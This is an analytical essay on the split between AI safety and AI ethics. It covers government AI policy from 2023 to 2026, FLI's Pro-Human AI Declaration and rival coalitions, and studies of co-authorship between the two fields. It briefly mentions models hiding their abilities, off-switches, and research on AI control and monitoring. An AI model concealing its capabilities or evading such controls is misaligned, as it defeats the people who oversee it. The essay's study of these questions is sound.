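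Before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners had objected in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) describes in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The British groups Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC) coordinated the letter, and the AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute were among those who signed it. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks, and complained that the government had marginalized the workers and communities AI affects most. They wrote that AI was already harming many people, such as workers fired by an algorithm and loan applicants judged by their postcode.

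The signatories wrote that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks," and did not call those risks imaginary. This reverses the order of the Center for AI Safety's both-and framing but has the same weakness, since an inspector who can audit lending software may still be unable to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

The signatories' main demand was for an "equal seat at the table," which is the fourth step on the scale of reciprocation. Harris had used the critics' examples in her speech, and the Bletchley governments had used the critics' vocabulary in the declaration, but the signatories wanted to take part in the drafting. Not all of them were conciliatory about future risks. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group contrasted the summit's "apocalyptic risks" with the automated systems that British public bodies were already using, which she said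 exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale.

### Repeal

Donald Trump defeated Harris in November 2024 and revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* places the revocation in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, the fifty-ninth entry in a list of Biden's policies. The first entry was a 2021 order on racial equity that had nothing to do with AI.

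Three days later, Trump issued a second order that told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). He made no exception for catastrophic risk. Companies no longer had to report the results of their safety tests, and the instructions on housing, hiring and criminal justice lapsed at the same time.

At first, the new administration was as hostile to the word "safety" as to the word "fairness." In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. In March, WIRED reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the AI Safety Institute, had sent its outside partners a revised research agreement. The agency had removed the terms "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness," and now wanted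 help with "reducing ideological bias."

Some protection against present harms survived under other names. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for agencies that use AI, removing the duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. But when software is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, an agency must still test it, assess its impact, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Those rules could help a family that lost a federal benefit because of an algorithm's mistake, but they would be less useful to a researcher trying to find out whether the mistakes fell mostly on one race.

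### Two institutes change their names

Britain's AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. Its founding plan covered dangerous abilities, loss of control, and societal harms such as biased outputs. On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

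The last two items are present harms, and the institute gained a team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. So the government still covered some present harms alongside future ones. It kept those that people commit on purpose and the police might investigate, and dropped bias, which usually arises when an ordinary organization uses a faulty product. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was deeply concerned that bias had been cut from the government institute's scope.

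The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was still responsible for testing models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers.

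### The Action Plan's edits

The administration set out its own AI policy on July 23, 2025, in *America's AI Action Plan*. In it, the administration told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use to decide which risks to check for.

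The plan does much more to address catastrophic risk. It gives CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, calls for screening customers who order synthetic DNA, and proposes a research program on AI control and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Several of these passages resemble safety advocates' own proposals. The plan still covers some present harms, with sections on retraining workers and on deepfakes used as false evidence in court.

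The policy still addressed bias, but by the summer of 2025 federal officials mainly used the term for models with politics they objected to, whereas in 2023 it had meant models that treated a Black tenant worse than a white one. One of three orders that accompanied the plan requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality," according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

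### The accord of September 2026

The government took seventeen months to restore anything like Biden's review of frontier models. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that created a voluntary pre-release review of the most capable models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order also set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse and strengthened agencies' defenses.

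The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and the executives called for a slowdown in September. By then the subject was politically awkward. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

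On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain to readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the one-page document clause by clause. Each company promised four layers of control:

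1. It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

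None of the clauses in that account mentions bias, labor or civil rights. A company could treat discrimination as a form of misalignment and monitor its models for it, but the accord gives it no particular reason to. The auditor only checks whether the controls are working as intended, so a hiring model that rejected older applicants could pass if no control was meant to prevent that.

The accord is "deliberately light-touch," according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Dario Amodei called it only "a start," while David Sacks was satisfied that the companies were "accepting responsibility." The text does allow for later laws. It set no dates, however, and the companies agreed on some only after a meeting with the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*,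 lists the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

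The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are internal, so each company can apparently decide how strict to be, which is the practice Heidy Khlaaf objects to. The half of the 2023 agenda that came back is weaker than it was. Biden's order required companies to hand over their test results, whereas the accord relies on auditors the companies hire.

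### Europe and India

The European Union addressed both kinds of harm in one binding law, the AI Act of 2024, and has kept both parts. The act restricts software that makes decisions about jobs, credit and welfare, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks. Bans on social scoring and on software that reads emotions at work, which address present harms, took effect in February 2025, six months before the duties on general-purpose models.

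Fairness has still lost priority in the EU. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help developers of the most capable models comply. It names four systemic risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft had also included large-scale discrimination. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules on software for hiring, credit and welfare from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It wanted to ease the burden on business and pointed out that the technical standards were late. The proposal did not delay the duties on developers of the most capable models, which had already begun.

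The international summits instead moved away from frontier risk. Their title no longer included "safety" by the Paris meeting in 2025, and India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The hosts organized it around "people, planet and progress" and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes. Leading AI companies promised to share anonymized data on how people use their models, which can help economists study jobs, and to improve tests of how the models perform in different languages and cultures. Governments at Bletchley had affirmed the importance of fairness and planned work on frontier risk, but frontier risk got much less attention in New Delhi. The hosts' concern for fairness was mostly about poorer countries' access to AI, which does little for tenants rejected by a landlord's software.

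### Shed or repealed?

Critics can read this history as confirming their warning. On their reading, catastrophic risk stayed on the agenda because it could be separated from fairness, which governments dropped to save it. Another reading is that a change of government in America removed both from the agenda, and catastrophic risk later returned through the language of national security.

The American documents of early 2025 support the rival reading. In his first orders, Trump made no attempt to keep the rules on catastrophe, and the revised research agreement dropped both "safety" and "fairness." He had his own reasons to oppose work on discrimination. He revoked the racial equity order in the same list of revocations, and later attacked Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in his campaign against state AI laws. He would almost certainly have done both even if nobody had ever mentioned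 extinction. Dropping fairness also did not save the companies' duty to report their tests, and that duty has not returned.

The British documents support the critics' reading. The Labour Party was in power before and after the renaming, and the same institute kept its work on weapons and loss of control while dropping its work on bias. American influence is likely, since the announcement came so soon after Vance's speech, but the British government still had to choose what to keep. The European code also supports the critics, because the officials who removed discrimination from the list of mandatory risks did not answer to Trump. The Action Plan fits both readings. A hostile administration wrote it, yet by July 2025 that administration was willing to fund research on AI control but not to leave the word "equity" in a voluntary guide.

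None of the documents records safety advocates offering to give up fairness in return for attention to catastrophe, and the governments' stated reasons were security, free speech and growth. The critics' prediction can be right without such a bargain. They said that attention to extinction would leave less room for present harms, and officials in Britain and Brussels did narrow their lists to the gravest dangers. But Britain kept fraud and child abuse on its list, so the choice can't have depended on whether a harm was present or future. An official can describe a bioweapon, a hacked hospital or a fraud as an attack by an enemy or a criminal, but a biased lending model is much harder to describe that way because the culprit is usually a bank going about its business.

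A later American administration's choices could provide the best evidence yet for deciding between the two readings. If a president sympathetic to civil rights restored mandatory reports on frontier models but not the guidance on tenant screening, Trump's hostility could no longer explain the difference in treatment.

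## Joint statements and coalitions: who signed and who stayed away

After the Trump administration repealed Biden's rules, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) looked for new allies outside government and the AI industry. Between October 2025 and September 2026 it won over teachers, actors, evangelical leaders, consumer advocates and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. Neither the critics at DAIR nor the AI Now Institute signed FLI's main text. AI Now helped hold a separate mass meeting that October.

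### From Asilomar to New Orleans

FLI used to look for allies inside the industry. In 2017 it drew up 23 principles for AI research at a conference at Asilomar in California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed them (Nguyen, 2026, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors also spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. By 2026 several of the people whose support FLI had sought were running the companies it wanted to restrain. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI co-founder, told Nguyen that the US government had been the one body able to control them and was now backing them.

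FLI first sought support from a wider public with a very short text, the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. FLI's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) names some of the first signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates. This was a joint signature, the third step on the scale of reciprocation, but the demand was entirely the safety camp's, with no clause on deepfakes for signatories who were worried about them.

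For the next statement, FLI's Max Tegmark invited people to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to a larger one in New Orleans on January 26–28, 2026, which about 90 people attended. Nobody from the industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because companies' size and money tend to make their view dominate such events.

The participants wrote the principles over several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans, where each had at least 94 percent support. FLI hosted the meeting, presumably paid for most of it, and wrote the preamble, which appears in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* under FLI's name alone. FLI published the declaration on March 4, around the time it launched an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million.

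Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not get to New Orleans but helped draft the text after months of talks with Tegmark. She told Nguyen that the union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it." Her union therefore reached the fourth step, writing demands jointly, while most of the other organizations signed a finished text.

### What the principles cover

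The declaration has 33 principles under five headings. Some fit more than one category, but a rough sorting looks like this:

| Concern | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly present harms | 12 | exploitation of children, children's growth, family bonds, chatbot testing, labels on AI content, false identity, addictive design, personal data, emotional data, individual liberty, dependence on AI, professional duties |
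| Mainly future risks | 6 | superintelligence, off-switches, self-replicating or self-improving systems, review of highly autonomous systems, irreversible changes to society, legal personhood for AI |
| Both | 15 | human control (two principles), honesty about capabilities, monopolies, shared prosperity, bailouts and exemptions, useful development, democratic consent, trustworthiness, liability (three principles), safety standards, regulatory capture, explaining failures |

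The principle on superintelligence repeats the October statement's two conditions almost word for word. Ethics critics could have written several of the other principles. Companies would have to describe their systems' capabilities and limitations honestly, which Timnit Gebru accuses them of failing to do. Chatbots should not claim experiences they lack, a rule Emily Bender would have little reason to oppose. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children.

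In the preamble, FLI also criticizes "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Gebru and Émile Torres list transhumanism first among the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, so on this point FLI sided with the critics against people often associated with its own movement. This partly answers the faith charge by showing that someone can fear superintelligence without hoping for a posthuman paradise.

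None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias, although FLI had listed discrimination among the harms it called "deeply concerning" in its 2023 FAQ. The principles also leave out policing, immigration enforcement, welfare decisions, the environment and the pay of the workers who label data. A tenant rejected by biased software could still appeal to the principle on failures, under which it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm and who is responsible, but she would first have to persuade someone that the rejection counted as a harm.

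A statement that needs nearly everyone's consent tends to leave out the points on which participants disagree. Joe Allen of Humans First, a former correspondent for Bannon's program, recalled that the group quickly agreed that AI alone should not run lethal autonomous weapons. The published text forbids AI control only of weapons of mass destruction, although its general principles on human control may cover other weapons. No public account mentions a proposal on discrimination, so it is unclear whether the group rejected one or never considered it.

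### Two lists of names

More than 200 organizations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. They include the safety groups FLI, ControlAI, Pause AI and Encode. Other signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, the democracy group Common Cause, several parents' groups, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

Meredith Whittaker's is the most surprising individual signature, and the clearest case of a leading ethics critic signing a text that FLI organized. Whittaker, who runs the Signal Foundation and co-founded AI Now, has called existential risk a "ghost story." She may not have changed her mind, because a person can want honest companies, private data and a ban on superintelligence without expecting extinction.

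Her old institute did not follow. AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League are absent from the list of organizations, as are prominent civil rights groups such as Color of Change. They had already joined a different coalition. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute announced the People's AI Action Plan, with which more than 90 groups answered Trump's plan of almost the same name. The two lists overlap only in part:

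| Organizations | People's AI Action Plan | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now, DAIR, Algorithmic Justice League | yes | no |
| Color of Change, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) | yes | no |
| Service workers' union SEIU, National Organization for Women | yes | no |
| American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen, TechEquity, Economic Security Project, Tech Oversight Project | yes | yes |
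| FLI, ControlAI, Pause AI, Encode | no | yes |

At least nine organizations joined both the declaration and the critics' coalition. SEIU and the National Organization for Women did not sign the declaration, but hostility to safety groups is unlikely to be the reason, since both had supported the safety camp's bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The safety camp's best-known organizations did not join the critics' coalition, whose announcement dealt with jobs, schools, hospitals, policing and energy and did not mention extinction. It is not public whether either side invited the other.

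The organizers' page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists staff from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), EPIC, the progressive Roosevelt Institute and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the people at the New Orleans meeting, though a listing does not prove that someone attended. None of the four organizations signed. In a short statement on the same page, Demand Progress, whose education fund did sign, says that everyone worried about AI is on the same side and that the tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" hurts both.

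AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League have given no known public reason for not signing, which counts as silence on the scale of reciprocation, so any explanation is partly a guess. One likely reason is the ban on superintelligence. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now regards claims about extinction as unsubstantiated, and her colleague Kate Brennan used a New York Times roundtable in October to steer discussion "away from abstract risk," according to AI Now Institute's *Press*. AI Now would find it awkward to endorse a text whose first section is mostly about keeping control of powerful machines. Distrust of FLI, which goes back to the pause letter, may also have been enough on its own.

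### What a signature proves

The number of signatories indicates little about the coalition's strength. Signing committed nobody to very much, since signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles and can attach reservations. Project Liberty Institute, which wants to give people more control over technology, wrote that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration. Anyone could also endorse the text through its website. Besides unions and churches, the organizations include a tutoring company, a site for sports photographs and a research network on extraterrestrial intelligence, and several are listed twice.

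It matters whom each signatory can speak for. FLI first said that the AFL-CIO had signed, but the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity, and The Verge corrected Nguyen's article. The difference would matter to a senator who fears losing labor's endorsement.

The principles are also popular, so endorsing them carries little risk. In FLI's own poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69 percent wanted superintelligence banned until somebody proves it safe, and 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI. An organization reveals more about its commitments by what it does when a principle becomes hard to uphold or a bill forces it to choose.

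By that test, some of the signatures have held up well. The signatories Encode, Public Citizen and Design It For Us helped start the petition against preemption that May. Three of the four plaintiffs in the November lawsuit against the AI companies had also signed. The declaration seems to have identified organizations willing to do more than sign. It did not necessarily cause either alliance, since many of these groups had already worked together in 2025 against the moratorium on state laws.

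### A coalition, a stage and a threat

FLI has since helped found a more permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which describes itself as more than 50 organizations on four continents. FLI sits on its steering committee with the philanthropic Omidyar Network, Project Liberty, the Montreal research institute Mila and Ergo Impact. They plan to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages, bring together countries other than the United States and China, and design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair."

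Sharing control of a program is close to the fourth step, and it gives FLI's partners more influence than a signature does. It could also produce disagreements, because "open" often means that anyone can download a model, which alarms safety advocates who worry about bioweapons. But the partners on the committee, who are deciding together what "fair" will mean, are mostly funders and research organizations that already have money and access. Neither AI Now nor the Algorithmic Justice League is a member.

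The alliance's largest public event was FLI's Pro-Human Assembly on September 15, a few days after several AI executives endorsed a slowdown. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) listed the planned speakers the day before. They included Jacob Coxon, Senator Bernie Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Weingarten and other labor leaders, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and the bereaved mother Megan Garcia. Curi's list included no AI ethics researchers.

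Sharing a stage is nearest to the second step, since each speaker can support the cause for different reasons and in different words. Weingarten's example of a good solution was an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training, which is far more modest than a ban on superintelligence. Garcia told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good child-safety law, because "we don't trade lives." Anton Leicht had complained that a broad coalition could not make trades, and Garcia, one of its most persuasive members, was refusing one on principle. She also had a good reason, since a law that overrode state rules might deprive other children of the protection her son lacked.

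Three weeks later, a group called Guardrails Action sent a letter to candidates for office. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that candidates would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. A threat like this can commit an ally to more than any declaration can. A progressive organization that opposed a friendly Democrat over AI would risk losing a vote for health care, housing and everything else it wanted. Taking that risk is the fifth step on the scale, and sending the letter risks much less than carrying out the threat.

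*I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind such alliances. Its writer managed Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises the Guardrails Alliance. The essay, written for safety advocates, presents AI safety as the populist left's old fight against corporate power. It argues that AI companies will resist any rule that meaningfully reduces existential risk because it would reduce their profits, and that they will resist laws against denying people health benefits, replacing workers without compensation or putting chatbots in schools for the same reason.

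Two groups can have the same opponent and still need different remedies. A higher corporate tax, for example, would reduce OpenAI's profits without making any model safer. The essay argues more convincingly that harms like lost benefits and lost jobs leave a society less able to withstand a catastrophe. If so, safety advocates have their own reason to oppose these harms, though nobody knows how much preventing them would reduce the risk of extinction.

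### The critics' own assembly

Mamdani, by then the mayor, spoke at a different gathering, the People's AI Assembly in New York. The AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization, held it on October 19. Their registration page, *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*, lists More Perfect Union's events arm as the payer. The other speakers included the former antitrust chief Lina Khan and the writers Arundhati Roy, Naomi Klein and Karen Hao. Coda Story's article "Who will get to define the danger?" described a crowd that spilled onto the balconies.

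The question in that headline explains the critics' distance from FLI better than disagreement over any single principle does. Eight days after FLI's assembly, when warnings of catastrophe filled the news, Domino and Weedon (2026) had argued in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that what experts present as objective risk reflects human choices about what to name, measure and address. If experts define risk as a technical property of models, the remedies will be technical too, and questions of rights and redress will come later or not at all. On this view, a group that signs someone else's list of dangers gives up the most important decision, which is what to include, even if it agrees with every item.

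The objection is only partly fair to the declaration, which covers liability at length and does not discuss benchmarks. It does fit how the text was produced, because FLI chose the guests and the people it did not choose could only accept or decline the result.

The two assemblies had different guest lists but some common ground on data centers. Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable, accused the federal government of abdicating its responsibility, and backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centers. Sanders, who was on FLI's program, had proposed a national moratorium that spring. Fewer data centers would mean less pollution for their neighbors and less computing power for training frontier models, so a safety advocate and an environmental justice group could each vote for a moratorium and so reach the second step without having met.

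Neither side seems to have invited the other to speak at its events. After the assembly, Brian Merchant, AI Now's journalist in residence, wrote about "the big tech defectors you're not hearing about." This was probably a criticism of the attention Coxon had received, and perhaps also a complaint on behalf of people like Gebru, who left the industry years earlier over harms that got fewer headlines. Hao had already led another independent effort, the AI Resist List, a global database released in May, according to Shaastra.

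Individuals work across the divide between AI safety and AI ethics more readily than institutions do. AI Now Institute's 2026 series of essays on AI policy, *Introducing the Series*, includes Whittaker and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, alongside Gebru, Hao and Klein. Whittaker and Tang both signed FLI's declaration, so AI Now evidently does not shun people for endorsing it.

### Does the populist right keep fairness advocates away?

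Bannon's name is the obvious reason a civil rights group might hesitate to sign, but the coalition's right wing extends beyond a few celebrities. Humans First, one of the signatories, employs Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, to run its conservative coalitions, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. An organization that fights the administration's immigration policy could lose its members' trust by signing alongside them.

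Judging by the dates, Steve Bannon's involvement was probably not the main reason the critics stayed away. DAIR rejected FLI's pause letter in March 2023, long before FLI was working with Bannon, and the critics formed their own coalition three months before he signed the Superintelligence Statement. His presence did not deter the teachers' union, Public Citizen, Common Cause or the Progressive Democrats of America, all of which had plenty of reasons to dislike him. Nor can it explain why the Heritage Foundation also stayed off the list. His name may have mattered more to groups such as the ACLU and EPIC, which were apparently interested enough to be on the organizers' page, though neither is known to have said so.

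The alliance may have affected the declaration's text more than its list of signatories. The People's AI Action Plan named immigration and policing as places where AI systems routinely violate people's rights. Bannon and a civil rights lawyer would be least likely to agree on those subjects, and the declaration covers neither. The present harms it does cover are mostly ones that conservative and progressive parents fear equally, such as a chatbot that manipulates a child. Javorsky said she kept hearing in New Orleans that "we will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless people got this one right, which sounds much like being told to wait to someone whom facial recognition has sent to jail.

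Safety advocates gain substantially from allying with conservatives. Republicans controlled Congress when FLI assembled the coalition, so a bill needed Republican votes. Conservative allies also make it harder to dismiss the movement as a project of the left, though David Sacks criticized Humans First on other grounds, calling it "a censorship power play." A fairness advocate could accept that the alliance is sound tactics and still decline to join, because the votes it wins are for other people's protections.

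A principle on discrimination might not break the coalition. One signatory, the American Security Foundation, studies antisemitism in language models, a form of bias, and many of the religious signatories would presumably want protection against religious discrimination. FLI could test this by proposing a thirty-fourth principle covering race, sex and religion and seeing who withdrew.

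## Do researchers in the two fields work together?

Co-authorship is stronger evidence of cooperation than signing a joint statement, because writing a paper together takes months rather than minutes. Several teams have collected data on who writes with whom in AI safety and AI ethics, where each field publishes, and how its papers treat the other field. Most papers in each field ignore the other. Among those that don't, ethics papers attack safety research far more often than the reverse.

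### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They had a language model discard papers on other subjects, which left 6,442. They then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

They measured the network's homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same camp. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work on safety, and each has written a paper with the other two, which makes three links. Dev, Ella and Femi work on ethics, and Ella has written with Dev and Femi, which makes two more. Carla and Dev have also written a paper together, which makes six. Five of the six links join people from the same camp, so homophily is 83 percent.

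The real network had nearly the same figure, 83.1 percent. If two camps of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

Roytburg and Miller's own table of authors suggests that the two fields may be less strongly segregated than they appear. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51 percent had used both safety and ethics terms, 27 percent only safety terms, and 22 percent only ethics terms. Yet Roytburg and Miller describe the links within a camp as joining people "exclusively focused" on one field.

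That description can't be right, because an author's label depends on the terms in all of that author's papers, and a joint paper counts for everyone who wrote it. If Carla and Dev write about fairness together, Carla is no longer purely a safety author. Two pure authors from opposite camps can never share a link, so a network of only pure authors would have 100 percent homophily. The 83.1 percent makes sense only if mixed authors were counted in the camp they leaned toward. Many of the links "within" a camp therefore probably involve people who have published on both subjects.

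The method itself also produces some of the measured segregation, because coauthors share the terms in their papers and so tend to get the same label. But the 51 percent figure overstates how many researchers bridge the two fields. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation," so an ethics researcher who validates a hiring model may count as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, used terms from both lists. The fields are probably less separate than the first figure suggests, but also less mixed than the 51 percent suggests.

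Roytburg and Miller's other headline result is that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people will connect almost any two groups in a research network, so this result is weak evidence about the divide.

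Their measure of distance is better evidence. They found that 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs are connected by five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. However, the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is even lower, at 15 percent, so ethics researchers are apparently far from each other as well as from safety researchers.

### The same conferences, different subjects

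Researchers in both fields publish mostly at large general conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213 that year. About two-thirds of the ethics papers and 97 percent of the safety papers appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing. Safety researchers seldom published at the three conferences devoted to ethics and society, where only 63 safety papers appeared over the six years.

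Even at the same conference, researchers in the two fields write about different things. Silva and Oduro found that 78 percent of ethics abstracts mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 11 percent of safety abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

The study's definitions explain part of this contrast. It counted most research on social bias in language models as ethics, and it did not count a paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk as mentioning harm to people. The study acknowledges that the first definition is a problem and partly gets around it by also recording the words each abstract used for racial harm, whatever the paper's field. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms.

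Safety papers about catastrophe were also rare, with only 28 mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by them, their dangerous abilities or biological risk. Most were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. This fits Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review of 383 safety papers, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). A safety researcher at one of these conferences is therefore more likely to be studying how a chatbot represents facts than how AI might cause human extinction, which should make working with ethics researchers easier.

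One good subject for joint work is the harm that safety measures can cause. Developers train models and build filters to prevent toxic output. Several of the papers that Silva and Oduro found showed that these safeguards harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. All of these papers presented the harm as an ethics problem, although a safety measure caused it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list conflicts between the two fields' safeguards among five promising subjects for collaboration.

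Silva and Oduro warn against reading their results as a case for absorbing research on race "into safety on safety's existing terms." Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have to address that objection in their plan for a single, broader field of AI safety.

### A conference meant for both

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has tried to bring the two fields together. The nonprofit was founded in 2024, and its president is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to its Surf Wiki article. ICT4Peace reports that the association held its first conference on February 6–7, 2025, at the OECD in Paris, with people from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Attendance was free but by invitation, and applicants had to submit a statement of interest or propose a talk or poster, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide.

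The second conference took place at UNESCO House in Paris on February 24–26, 2026 (Werner, 2026, *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*). More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. The program included topics that concern the ethics camp. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session that included an index of AI and human rights.

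Roytburg and Miller, whose paper appeared in the association's proceedings, praise the conference but note that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks with reviewers from both fields.

Some participants were less impressed. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly from the conference's attendees. One interviewee complained that "the safety groups have money and presence." Another thought attempts to connect the fields "didn't quite work this year."

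Bo and colleagues' study was mainly about research on people, such as interviews, surveys and experiments with users. Respondents from every discipline valued such research more than they practiced it. Technical researchers rated it less useful than sociotechnical researchers did, and they collaborated least across disciplines. Yet the disciplines mostly agreed on how serious four sample risks were, including biased decisions and human extinction. These respondents apparently disagreed more about how to study harms than about which harms to fear.

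Money and career pressures also keep researchers apart. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had planned a $300,000 study of people working with AI but lost the grant. A doctoral student said their adviser only wanted better benchmark scores, and planned to slip social questions into work that still looked like ordinary AI research. A technical researcher in a highly theoretical group avoided human studies for fear that people would dismiss them as "woman" research. Grants and second advisers might help with these problems, but a joint declaration would not solve any of them.

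Bo and colleagues also worry about "human-washing," in which researchers add human subjects to a study to make it look rigorous. Their sample probably makes relations between the fields look better than they are, since people who attend a conference on safe and ethical AI have shown some interest in both. They grouped respondents by discipline, not by camp, so "technical" only roughly corresponds to "safety."

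### Four ways to treat the other field

Authors who never write together may still read and answer each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested this with 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, most of them from 35 organizations and from individual researchers. The full text was available for 3,531 papers, and a language model scored each of these on two scales from 1 to 4.

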